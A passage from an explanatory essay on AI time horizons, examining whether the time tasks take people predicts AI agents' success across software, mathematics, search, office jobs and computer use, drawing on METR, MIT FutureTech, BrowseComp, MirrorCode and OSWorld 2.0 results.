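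The choice of tasks mattered about as much as any of this. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of METR's suite, changed most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, each counted as 8 hours long. On each of four of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on these tasks. Barry thinks the model is simply very good at this kind of work, in which the agent keeps adjusting a program to improve a measured result.

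## Whether the prediction holds in other kinds of work

Most jobs involve little or no programming, so a difficulty measure that worked only for software would be of limited use to employers and forecasters. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, was the first systematic attempt to find out whether how long a task takes people also predicts AI success outside software.

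### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR ran almost no new experiments. It chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and many models had published scores. It then fitted its usual success curve with two adjustments. It allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and where people often failed, it lengthened the human time to include failed attempts. For example, people succeeded 72% of the time on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software, so METR divided each recorded time by 0.72.

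METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope for benchmarks that had separate scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups. It excluded any of these benchmarks from its main analysis if most models had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

When a benchmark had only an overall score, METR could not estimate the slope, so it calculated the horizon using 0.6, the average slope from its own tasks. This assumption has little effect on the horizon when an agent solves about half the tasks, but a large effect when it solves nearly all of them. For example, if every task takes a person 2 minutes and an agent solves 90% of them, its horizon is about 25 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and nearly 15 hours with a slope of 0.25.

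| Kind of work | Source of the human times | Does human time predict success? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | Rule of thumb for easy, medium and hard problems | Yes, more strongly than on METR's own tasks |
| Competition mathematics | Exam length and estimated success rates | Yes, for weak and strong models |
| Graduate-level science questions | Notes by the experts who checked them | Yes for weaker models, hardly for the best |
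| Questions about videos | Length of the video | Hardly at all |
| Visual computer use | Recordings of people doing the tasks | Not tested (slope assumed) |
| Driving | Distance and assumed speed | Not tested (constant failure rate assumed) |

The strongest result is for LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Thomas Kwa assigned 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones had taken him while preparing for job interviews. These estimates imply a slope of about 1.4. For the slope to be as gentle as on METR's own tasks, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, rather than five times as long. METR suspects that hard problems are harder in ways other than length, such as needing a cleverer idea. If so, human time predicts success well here partly because problems that take longer are also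 harder in these other ways.

The mathematics times also reflect how often people fail. For a mock version of the AIME competition, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then adjusted for estimated success rates, which fall from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. The last question therefore counts as about 49 times as long as the first, mostly because of the adjustment for success rates. This is a reasonable way to measure human difficulty, but it makes the result weaker evidence that completion time alone predicts where AI agents succeed.

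On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, success rates fell steeply with question length for GPT-4 Turbo but only gradually for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR found that the relationship also weakened on video questions as models improved. One possible cause is that a strong model's few remaining failures come mostly from faulty questions, which can be any length.

### Horizons in different fields

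METR put the best models' horizons in software, mathematics and science at between 50 and 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The median OSWorld task takes a person about 112 seconds, but according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, the best systems of 2025 solved just over 40% of them. Horizons for visual computer use were growing about as fast as those for software but were roughly two years behind.

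These levels date from the first half of 2025, and models have since improved greatly on most of the benchmarks, but the gap between fields matters more here. An agent whose horizon is 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use will usually fail a 10-minute computer task, even though its software horizon suggests it should nearly always succeed. A single horizon can't describe both kinds of work, even if human time orders the tasks within each one well. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a later and harder test, also found that software trends carried over only partly to computer use.

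METR calculated the figure for driving differently, using reports from Tesla owners on how far the car's driver-assistance system went before a person had to take over. It converted miles into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a takeover as success on an hour-long task. With a constant chance of failure per minute, the horizon is ln 2, or 0.69, times the average time between takeovers. The horizon doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than in software. But a longer drive is just more of the same driving, so the calculation assumes that longer tasks are harder and can't test whether they are. Owners may also have used the system only where they expected it to work, and METR thought that Waymo's driverless cars were probably far ahead.

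METR said it still needed success rates on individual tasks for OSWorld, the web-browsing test WebArena, a set of school mathematics problems and a robotics test. So its comparison used only about half of the benchmarks to test whether human time predicts success. It also left out nearly all the skills of managers and nurses, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

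### Video length and price are not human time

The slope for video questions was clearly below METR's minimum. On the Video-MME benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in these groups are 1 minute and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.14. Extending the curve would put the model's horizon at more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test. An early version of the comparison, *Cross-domain time horizon*, listed video among the fields with horizons similar to software's. The full version gave no horizon for video because the link between length and difficulty was too weak.

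But a person may need only a few minutes to answer a question about an hour-long film, because they can skip to the relevant scene. METR therefore tried a closer measure of human time on another benchmark, CG-Bench, which records how many seconds of each video are needed for the answer. When METR ran GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions, the success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. This measure still excludes the time a person spends finding the footage and thinking about it.

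METR's explanation is that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. The questions are about the same length and require the viewer to combine about the same number of scenes. This fits the argument that length makes a task harder when the extra length adds steps that must all go right.

A similar problem may explain why price didn't predict o1's success on SWE-Lancer's freelance programming jobs. Besides the hours a job takes, a client's price may reflect urgency, budget or how unpleasant the work is. Without recorded hours for the same jobs, nobody can tell whether human time also fails to predict success on SWE-Lancer or price is a poor substitute for it. METR suggests reporting the share of jobs completed or the money earned instead of a "task value horizon".

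The two results show that a plausible substitute for human time can fail to predict agents' success, even in a familiar field. This matters because most benchmarks have no timed human attempts and so have to rely on a substitute. Neither result shows that human time itself predicts poorly, because neither test measured it.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at MIT's FutureTech group, ran a much broader test in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They contrast two patterns of AI progress. In the "crashing waves" pattern, success falls steeply with task length, so a better model suddenly becomes able to do tasks just beyond the old limit. In the "rising tides" pattern, success barely changes with length, so a better model improves a little on tasks of every length. The preliminary version, from March 2026, covered just over 3,000 tasks. The current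 version, from July, covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations by workers.

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 screened 18,786 task descriptions and kept the 63% for which it estimated that a text-only AI model could cut the time a worker needs by more than 10%. GPT-5 then turned each remaining description into specific examples of up to about 150 words, which had to contain all the necessary information and require only a text answer. In one example, a restaurant worker has to prepare three itemized bills when the till has broken down. In another, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme at a factory.

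The researchers gave the examples to 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, that answered in at most 700 words. They recruited American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation and did not tell them that AI had written the answers. Each worker first confirmed that the example was realistic, then rated answers from five models from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant that it matched an average worker's quality, and a 9 meant that it was better. The worker also estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the tasks had estimates above 25 hours.

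The models reached a score of at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 50%, and 9 in 27%. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of an acceptable answer by 0.27. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the slope is about 0.08 per doubling, a third of METR's minimum of 0.25.

Mertens and colleagues' fitted curve is so flat that a time horizon is useless. For the same models, the curve crosses 50% success at about 100 hours and 80% at about 3 seconds, which is far shorter than any task in the survey.

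Average success still falls steadily as tasks get longer. The researchers sorted the tasks by length into 25 groups of equal width on a logarithmic scale, 23 of which contained tasks, and a straight line accounted for 90% of the variation in average success between groups. But for leading models in the second quarter of 2024, the predicted success rate falls only from 67% on 6-minute tasks to 44% on 5-day tasks, so knowing a particular task's length would be little help in deciding whether to give it to a model.

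The slope is shallow in every kind of job. The table lists a selection of the 22 job families, and its last column converts the researchers' estimates to slopes per doubling.

| Job family | Average human time | Acceptable answers | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 hours | 66% | 0.12 |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 hours | 55% | 0.10 |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 hours | 56% | 0.09 |
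| Management | 16.8 hours | 56% | 0.08 |
| Business and finance | 13.7 hours | 56% | 0.05 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 hours | 65% | 0.02 (could be zero) |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 50% | −0.02 (could be zero) |

The leading models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The log-odds of success rose by about 0.41 a year on tasks of all lengths, and the slope hardly changed between models from 2023–24 and those from 2025.

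Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's trend largely because their curve is flat, so a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at a given success rate. With METR's slope of 0.6, the same gain of 0.41 a year would give a doubling time of about 17 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

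### Why the curve is so much flatter

METR's inclusion of tasks that take only seconds doesn't explain the difference. Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data with one curve for all models and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.33 per doubling. Leaving out the shortest tasks reduced the tenfold figure only to 0.99. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Average success fell by about 7 percentage points per doubling on METR's whole suite and by nearly 8 on the longer software tasks alone, compared with about 2 in the job survey.

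The true gap is probably wider than these figures imply. The refitted slope of 0.33 is lower than METR's average of 0.6 for individual models, probably because fitting one curve to weak and strong models together flattens it. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to each model in their survey, and few of those curves were steeper than the combined one. When each model is fitted separately, METR's slope is therefore about seven times as steep as the survey's.

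Random errors in human times flatten a curve, because some short tasks are counted as long and some long tasks as short. Workers in the survey estimated the task times instead of measuring them, nearly always after reading the AI answers. Mertens and colleagues tested whether such errors could explain the flatter curve by adding random errors to the workers' estimates. The typical error had to be a factor of 5.5 to flatten a slope of 1.08 to 0.27, and they call an error that large implausible.

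This test overstates how much error it would take to flatten the slope. It treats the workers' estimates as the true times and adds errors to them, but the estimates already contain errors, so the true times must vary less than the reported ones. If three-quarters of the variance in the reported times is error, the measured slope is a quarter of the true slope. Given the spread of the reported times, a typical error of only about a factor of 2.4 would be enough to cause this. METR researchers' own estimates are typically off by a factor of about 2. If the workers' estimates are equally noisy, the true slope is about 0.16 per doubling instead of the measured 0.08.

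The job families provide a rough check, since averaging hundreds of estimates cancels most random errors. A line through the average times and success rates of all 22 families, weighted by the number of evaluations, has a slope of about 0.15. The families differ in much besides length, so the close agreement between the two calculations may be partly luck. But both suggest that timing errors reduce the measured slope by about half, and that without those errors it would still be below 0.25.

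Errors in estimates can also make a curve steeper. For the financial modelling tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), an expert's estimates ranged from 8 to 16 hours and averaged 12.5. The analysts who did the work took between 6.5 and 35 hours, and more than 18 on average. If estimates cover a narrower range than real times, as they did here, a doubling of estimated time represents more than a doubling of real time.

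The choice of quality cut-off doesn't explain why the success curve is flatter in the survey than in METR's data. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. The survey used nine levels of quality, which Mertens and colleagues converted to a yes or no before fitting the curve. They tried three cut-offs, and the slope per tenfold increase in task length was 0.27 for acceptable answers, 0.26 for average quality and 0.21 for superior quality. A stricter cut-off lowered the success rate but didn't make the curve steeper.

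Unreliable judgments may partly explain why the slope is only 0.08. Each example received about five evaluations, but normally all from the same worker, so very few examples were judged by a second person. If workers' verdicts were wrong at random 20% of the time, a true slope of 0.6 would appear as about 0.36 near the middle of the curve. Reducing it to 0.08 would take an error rate of about 43%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

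Judging errors could have a larger effect if they depend on task length. If workers catch most mistakes in short, exact tasks but miss many in long, open-ended ones, success rates will seem to fall less with task length than they really do. For example, one model put the wrong price for calamari on two of the restaurant bills, and the worker who judged it noticed factual errors. Nobody can check a leadership programme in the same way without running it for nine months.

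**Selection of text tasks.** GPT-4 removed the tasks on which it expected AI to be of little help. If it removed more of the long tasks than the short ones, the long tasks that remained would be unusually suitable for AI. Selection can have a large effect in usage data. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours for requests through Anthropic's programming interface, which mostly come from businesses, and about 19 hours for requests in its chat app. METR's figure for the same model was about 2 hours.

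Anthropic says the difference arises because people bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage and can split up the work and correct mistakes along the way. Claude's success rate also falls slowly as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, success on business requests was about 60% for tasks under an hour and 45% for tasks over five hours. If typical tasks in the two groups take 30 minutes and 8 hours, the slope of the curve is about 0.15. However, Claude judged whether it had succeeded and estimated how long the tasks would take a human.

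The way the MIT survey selected tasks also changed what a long task involved. Every task had to fit in a short prompt, and 84% of the answers had fewer than 600 words. The leadership programme would take a specialist a week, but the model only had to describe it. The model had no files to open, no colleagues to consult and no early results that could show the plan was failing. Mertens and colleagues worry that the word limit may have hurt performance on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. But the limit also removes most of the steps at which an agent could go wrong.

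The results for computer and mathematical jobs support this explanation. These jobs are the closest to METR's field and took humans 20 hours on average, yet their slope was only 0.09, so the field of work can't be the main reason for the difference. METR's agents had to produce working programs, whereas the models in the survey wrote a few hundred words about the job.

AI's success rate could fall steeply with task length within each kind of task but less steeply overall, if longer tasks tend to be kinds that AI does well. Mertens and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing tasks only within occupations. The slope flattened to 0.17 per tenfold increase in length, so differences between occupations do not hide a steep curve. But a restaurant worker's short tasks may be exact calculations and the long ones written plans, and a comparison within the occupation would still mix the two.

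Mertens and colleagues offer a formula that shows why the slope alone can't settle the matter. They suppose that the number of steps that must all go right grows as human time to the power γ. The steepness of the curve is then

slope = γ / σ

where σ measures how much the number of steps a model can complete before a fatal mistake varies for reasons other than length. A flat curve can therefore mean that longer tasks have few extra critical steps, or that other differences between tasks matter so much that they swamp the effect of length. The formula doesn't include errors in timing or grading, which would flatten the curve further.

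### Data that would decide between the explanations

Timing errors are the easiest to check. The researchers could time professionals on a few hundred of the survey's tasks and refit the curve with the measured times. If the slope rose from 0.08 to about 0.15, that would confirm the rough calculations above. A rise to 0.6 would mean that noise had hidden a relationship as strong as METR's. Having two or three more judges grade the same answers would show how often verdicts are wrong and whether judges agree less about long tasks.

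To test the effects of selection and of short written answers, researchers need long jobs with real deliverables. They could start with the tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Of these tasks, 220 are public. An evaluator could give agents the full job on some runs and ask only for a 700-word answer on others. If success fell steeply as jobs got longer on the full-job runs, but hardly at all on the short-answer runs, the survey's format would be the main cause of its flat curve.

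The mix of tasks is harder to rule out, because no two jobs differ only in length. Zhao recommends testing the same task at two lengths. One example task in the survey is to draw up a hotel's staff rota for a single weekend, and a longer version could cover four weekends under the same rules. An evaluator would record human times for both versions, run each agent several times on each, and compare the results between versions. If agents did much worse on the longer versions, but the curve across all tasks stayed flat, the mix would be hiding the effect of length. If they did almost equally well on both, human time would be a poor guide to difficulty in that kind of work, even with perfect timing and grading.

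## Tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI

Evaluators who use human time to predict AI success assume that whatever slows a person down also gives an agent more chances to fail. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein describes human time as a rough stand-in for the number of actions a task requires, leaving expertise aside. But people also spend hours reading, looking things up and trying one idea after another, and they get tired. An agent reads quickly, knows many facts, can make many attempts at once and doesn't tire. Human time can therefore overstate how hard a task is for AI, and each of these differences should cause mismatches on different kinds of tasks.

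### What slows people down but not agents

An agent's fast reading should matter most on tasks that people spend mostly reading, however long the tasks are. In the earlier example, an agent with a 2-hour horizon had a 23% chance of completing an 8-hour task. If seven of the eight hours are reading that adds no difficulty for the agent, the task is only as hard as a one-hour task, and the chance rises to 65%. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a result near this extreme. The model scored 96.3% on a test of picking out the right one of eight similar items in a text of 512,000 to about a million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 25 to 50 hours to read that much.

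Agents can recall many facts without looking them up, which METR gives as one reason they finish tasks faster than people. Rein's example is a task about MD5, an old algorithm that turns any text into a short code called a hash. The solver must find two inputs that produce the same hash in a modified version of MD5. Rein says this takes expertise more than a long series of actions, because the solver has to know which published attacks to adapt. If recall explains the agent's advantage, that advantage should disappear on tasks that depend on facts newer than its training data.

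Parallel attempts help because a person tries ideas in turn, and every try adds to human time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance of success each would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if results vary from run to run and someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Results often vary less than this calculation assumes. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program works without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. Four independent attempts would have raised this to 96%, but the figure OpenAI reports is 68.7%, because many of the tasks were beyond the model.

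If stamina matters, agents should do best on long, monotonous work. Rein mentions that the people METR pays to attempt tasks sometimes get bored and stop. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence without human times for both kinds of work. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) found that agents give up too. After a wrong turn or a failed tool call, they often concluded that a broad search was impossible and submitted an empty table.

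### BrowseComp

All four causes can operate in search-heavy work. The best-known test of such work is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started from a known fact and added clues until only that fact fitted. They made sure that a few simple web searches didn't reveal the answer and that leading AI models of the time couldn't find it. They made the question harder if another person found the answer within ten minutes. The resulting 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check.

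In a test described in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted. They had to work on a question for at least two hours before giving up. GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5% on BrowseComp and Claude Opus 5 scores 90.8%. Using several agents together also helps a little, raising Claude Opus 4.8's score from 84.3% with one agent to 88.5% in a table from R&D World (2026).

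Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoBrowseComp* that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web, which makes these scores hard to interpret. They built a similar test whose answers depend on facts from 2026. People given up to two hours per question solved 24% of the English questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 46.2% with web search and 9.0% without it. The agents were limited to 40 tool calls per question, and the researchers had already removed any question that all six of their trial models could answer.

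The agent found the answer about twice as often as people did, but this doesn't show that human time overstates the difficulty, because a human-time scale compares an agent's success on these questions with its success on other tasks that take people as long. METR normally averages the times of successful attempts only, which here took less than two hours. At METR's average slope, Claude Opus 4.6, with its horizon of about 12 hours, should solve more than 82% of the English questions, but it solved 44.8%.

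The forecast is closer to the agent's actual score if we account for people's failures. Dividing two hours by people's 24% success rate, as METR did with its times for OSWorld, gives up to about 8 hours per question, and the formula then gives Opus 4.6 a 58% chance. With either estimate of human time, the questions were harder for the agent than that time suggests. The limit on tool calls explains some of the shortfall, since Opus 4.6 exceeded it on 26% of the questions, and the estimate of the model's horizon is very uncertain. On BrowseComp, the same method gives about 7 hours per question. A model with a horizon of one working week should solve about 82% of such questions, which is not far below GPT-6 Astra's score.

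### Knowing the answer before searching

Two sets of search questions that people find equally hard show a clearer mismatch. LiveBrowseComp has 335 BrowseComp-style questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. In one, the task is to identify a piece of software with a security flaw from clues that include a Canadian developer whose name contains a word for a bird that builds a home. People solved 31% of these questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp, and took about as long on both sets.

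All eleven agents scored 14 to 36 percentage points lower on the new questions. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72% to 43%, a drop of 1.2 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of length, we would expect the same drop if the questions had become four times as long.

The likely explanation is that the models recall many of the BrowseComp answers. Without search tools, one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts, while no model reached 2% on the new questions. *LiveBrowseComp* also reports that more than half of the agents' search terms came from the model's own guesses rather than from anything it had found. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, the agents averaged 6.2%, whereas the same models had averaged 26.1% without search. Agents therefore seem to use search largely to confirm what they already suspect,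 and they do badly when they find no confirmation.

When the agents couldn't rely on recall, they scored 28% to 43%, not far from people's 31%. Fast reading and stamina gave them little advantage, although the researchers didn't let them summarize earlier work when they ran out of room for text, which may have lowered their scores. The larger gap between people and Opus 4.8 on EvoBrowseComp suggests that some advantage remains. But a search that takes a person two hours can be easy or hard for an agent, depending on what the model learned in training, which human time doesn't measure.

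### Programming projects that take people weeks

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests whether agents can rebuild an entire program without its source code. The agent has no internet access, but it can read the program's documentation, run the original with any input and test its own version on sample cases. Epoch AI hides about a third of the test cases so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

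Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives the example of gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that rebuilding it would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. If Opus 4.7 had the same 12-hour horizon as Opus 4.6, the usual formula would give it a 16% chance of completing a two-week task and a 3% chance of completing a 17-week task.

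One success can't refute a 16% forecast, and Epoch AI chose this one as an example. Task length, or something that increases with it, also still limits what agents can do. When the full benchmark came out in July, Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 466* that AI systems could complete week-long programming tasks but not the hardest ones.

Recall may again partly explain the results, because the original programs are open source and their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild some they had memorized. It concludes that memorization may contribute to the results but doesn't dominate them.

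The agents could also use far more tokens than in METR's earlier tests. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, while Rein put METR's limit at around 8 million in September 2025. If agents fail some long tasks because they run out of tokens, a horizon measured under a tight limit will be too short, and success under a generous limit will seem to contradict it.

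### Problems that nobody has solved

Open research problems cannot be placed on a human-time scale, because METR calculates human time from successful attempts and these problems have none. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. The model also improved part of a result on unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had improved for over 80 years.

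One could try to estimate a human time for such a problem from people's failures. Rein mentions survival analysis, a method from medicine, which would treat someone who gives up after ten hours as evidence that the task takes more than ten hours. But mathematicians don't record the hours they spend on a problem, and they build on each other's partial results, so 80 calendar years could represent 5 years of work or 500. Once someone publishes a proof, we could time other people working through it, but that would measure how long the proof takes to understand, not to discover.

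Successes on open problems are also a poor sample, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve. A fixed list of problems would help. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses one that Epoch AI has made, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. If some models solve a problem on the list and others don't, researchers can estimate how hard it is for AI without knowing how long it would take a person.

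### Does the splitting rule repair the scale?

METR doesn't count easily split work as one long task. This rule excludes some of the most obvious mismatches between human and AI difficulty, such as finding a few specific passages in 10 million words of text. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 83 eight-hour days, while a thousand people could finish in 40 minutes. For tasks like this, the rule in effect replaces one person's working time with the time a large team would need.

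The rule is reasonable because the many-steps argument doesn't cover tasks made of independent pieces. An evaluator can also apply the rule to a task description before any agent has tried the task. If METR excluded only tasks that agents had already done easily, it would just be protecting the scale from counterexamples.

Many tasks can be only partly divided among people. Once someone had designed the overall structure of gotree, 40 engineers could write one command each, and the project might take days instead of weeks. Several people could divide up the clues in a BrowseComp question, but some clues are useful only after another has been solved. The rule doesn't determine how long either task is, and different readings of it could easily change the recorded human time by a factor of ten.

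Tasks that split easily into parts can also be hard for agents. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 200 tasks that involve collecting many separate facts in a table. One asks for the date, name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, a table of 533 rows and 2,665 facts. Each fact is easy to find, but a single error or omission counts as failure. An agent that gets each fact right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole table right only 7% of the time.

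People took an average of 2.33 hours on these tasks. Assuming METR's average slope, o3's horizon of 110 minutes implies a success rate of about 45%. But o3 succeeded only 4.5% of the time alone and 5.1% as a team of agents, which was the best result of any system. Ten people working alone attempted two tasks each and got only 20% exactly right, even though they could use AI assistants. If we count their failures, the average human time rises to nearly 12 hours and the forecast for o3 falls to 17%, which is still much too high.

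Under the splitting rule, the concert table is a short task done 533 times. This correctly suggests that an agent can find any one concert, but the person who asked for the table wants to know whether it will be complete. The rule therefore removes some counterexamples but does not extend the scale to this kind of work. A better fix would be to record, for each task, the human time per piece and the number of pieces that must all be right.

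### Is cheap checking the real explanation?

A BrowseComp answer, a rebuilt program and a mathematical proof are all easier to check than to produce. Agents may do well on such tasks because they can easily reject wrong answers, with their strengths in searching mattering little. People benefit from easy checking too, since an engineer rebuilding gotree could run the same tests as the agent. Easy checking therefore explains why these tasks are hard for people and easy for agents only if agents gain more from it, most plausibly because they can make and check more attempts.

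Agents score lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, even though the answers in both are short and easy to check. This is evidence that ease of checking doesn't fully explain their success on BrowseComp.

*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen et al., 2026) provides a more direct test. In its benchmark, VERITAS, an agent might have to find the one song by a given artist whose title produces a particular MD5 hash. The agent can check a title with a line of code. But similar titles have completely different hashes, so neither the hash nor a wrong guess gives any hint about where to look, and the agent has to list the artist's songs and test them one by one. By contrast, someone looking for a piano ballad from 2003 can type those words into a search engine and get a short list.

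An agent that checks T of N candidates has a T/N chance of finding a single target and about a (T/N)^k chance of finding all of k targets. If it checks 80% of the candidates, it has an 80% chance of finding a single target but only a 41% chance of finding all the targets when there are four.

Perfect checks were not enough for GPT-5 to solve most of these tasks. It found the answer at least once in four attempts on 47.5% of medium tasks, 32.7% of hard ones and 20.0% of extra-hard ones. Single attempts at the extra-hard tasks also succeeded 20.0% of the time on average, so the extra attempts didn't help. GPT-5 also searched less on the tasks that required more searching, averaging about 110 searches and page visits on medium tasks and 37 on extra-hard ones.

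Wu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more thorough. The tools could also explain part of the failure, because a separate AI model extracted the relevant text from each page. If that model left out a song or changed one letter of a title, the hash would not match. The results show that a search can be hard for agents even when its answer is quick to check, but nobody timed people on these tasks, so it's unclear whether agents do worse than human time predicts.

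The table shows four of the tests. Only the first two rows use the same model, so each of the others is best read as a comparison between people and an agent of the time.

| Test | Can the agent rely on recall? | Is checking cheap? | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Often | Yes | 30% | 72% (GPT 5.4) |
| LiveBrowseComp | Hardly ever | Yes | 31% | 43% (GPT 5.4) |
| VERITAS, extra hard | In part | Yes | Not tested | 20% (GPT-5, four attempts) |
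| WideSearch | In part | For each fact, but not for completeness | 20% | 5% (o3, team of agents) |

### Searches with poor feedback

Easy checking still seems to matter, because agents do badly when they can't tell whether they have finished. A missing row in a WideSearch table produces no error message. Wong and colleagues found that the systems missed correct entries more often than they included wrong ones. The systems often failed to break the request into enough separate searches, or stopped after a few failed searches. The best systems in *DeepSearchQA* (2026) were fully correct on about 66% of questions that require a complete set of answers. These results are from older models, so the failure rates may have fallen since.

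Even when the evidence is available, agents don't always recognize it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) placed the page with the answer first in the search results for two open models, but they often didn't open it. When Ganguly gave the models the decisive passage directly, accuracy rose by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. Even with the passage, Nemotron used up its search budget without giving an answer in 19 of 51 cases.

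*SearchAuditor* (2026) examined failed searches by eight agents and found that only 22.8% of the failures happened because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. The agents' median number of tool calls per failed search ranged from 5 to 75. Missing evidence explained 16% to 19% of failures for the agents that searched most and 29% to 33% for those that searched least. More than half of the heavy searchers' failures came from mishandling possible answers or overlooking one of the question's conditions. Nearly half of all tool calls came after the decisive mistake, and none of them repaired it.

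## Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined skills like walking and recognizing faces over millions of years, so they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is much more recent and takes people slow, conscious effort.

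If this is right, tasks that depend on evolved skills should be harder for AI than the time people spend on them suggests. An evolved skill takes a person almost no time to use, however much computation it requires.

The paradox holds much less for still images than it used to. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on the crowded screens of professional software, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for transcribing printed string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Agents have had more trouble with screens that change while they work.

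### A day's office work on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, tests agents on 108 complete computer workflows. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old web portal. It must read the company's rules, match receipts with bank records, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. It must also ask the user to settle one inconsistency, and an email that changes the claim can arrive while it is working.

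The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Each workflow has an average of 27 checks, and an agent completes it only if the final result passes all of them. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows at a cost of about $72 each. With partial credit, its average score was 54.8%. On the original OSWorld, leading agents of the same period scored 79% to 83%.

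These results are far below what would be expected from software horizons. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the workflows. If it had the same 12-hour horizon as Opus 4.6, the usual formula with a slope of 0.6 would give it an 85% chance of completing a task of the median length, 1.6 hours. An 18% success rate corresponds to a horizon of about 17 minutes, roughly 43 times shorter. This figure is rough because it treats every workflow as having the median length, but it is close to METR's 2025 estimate that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

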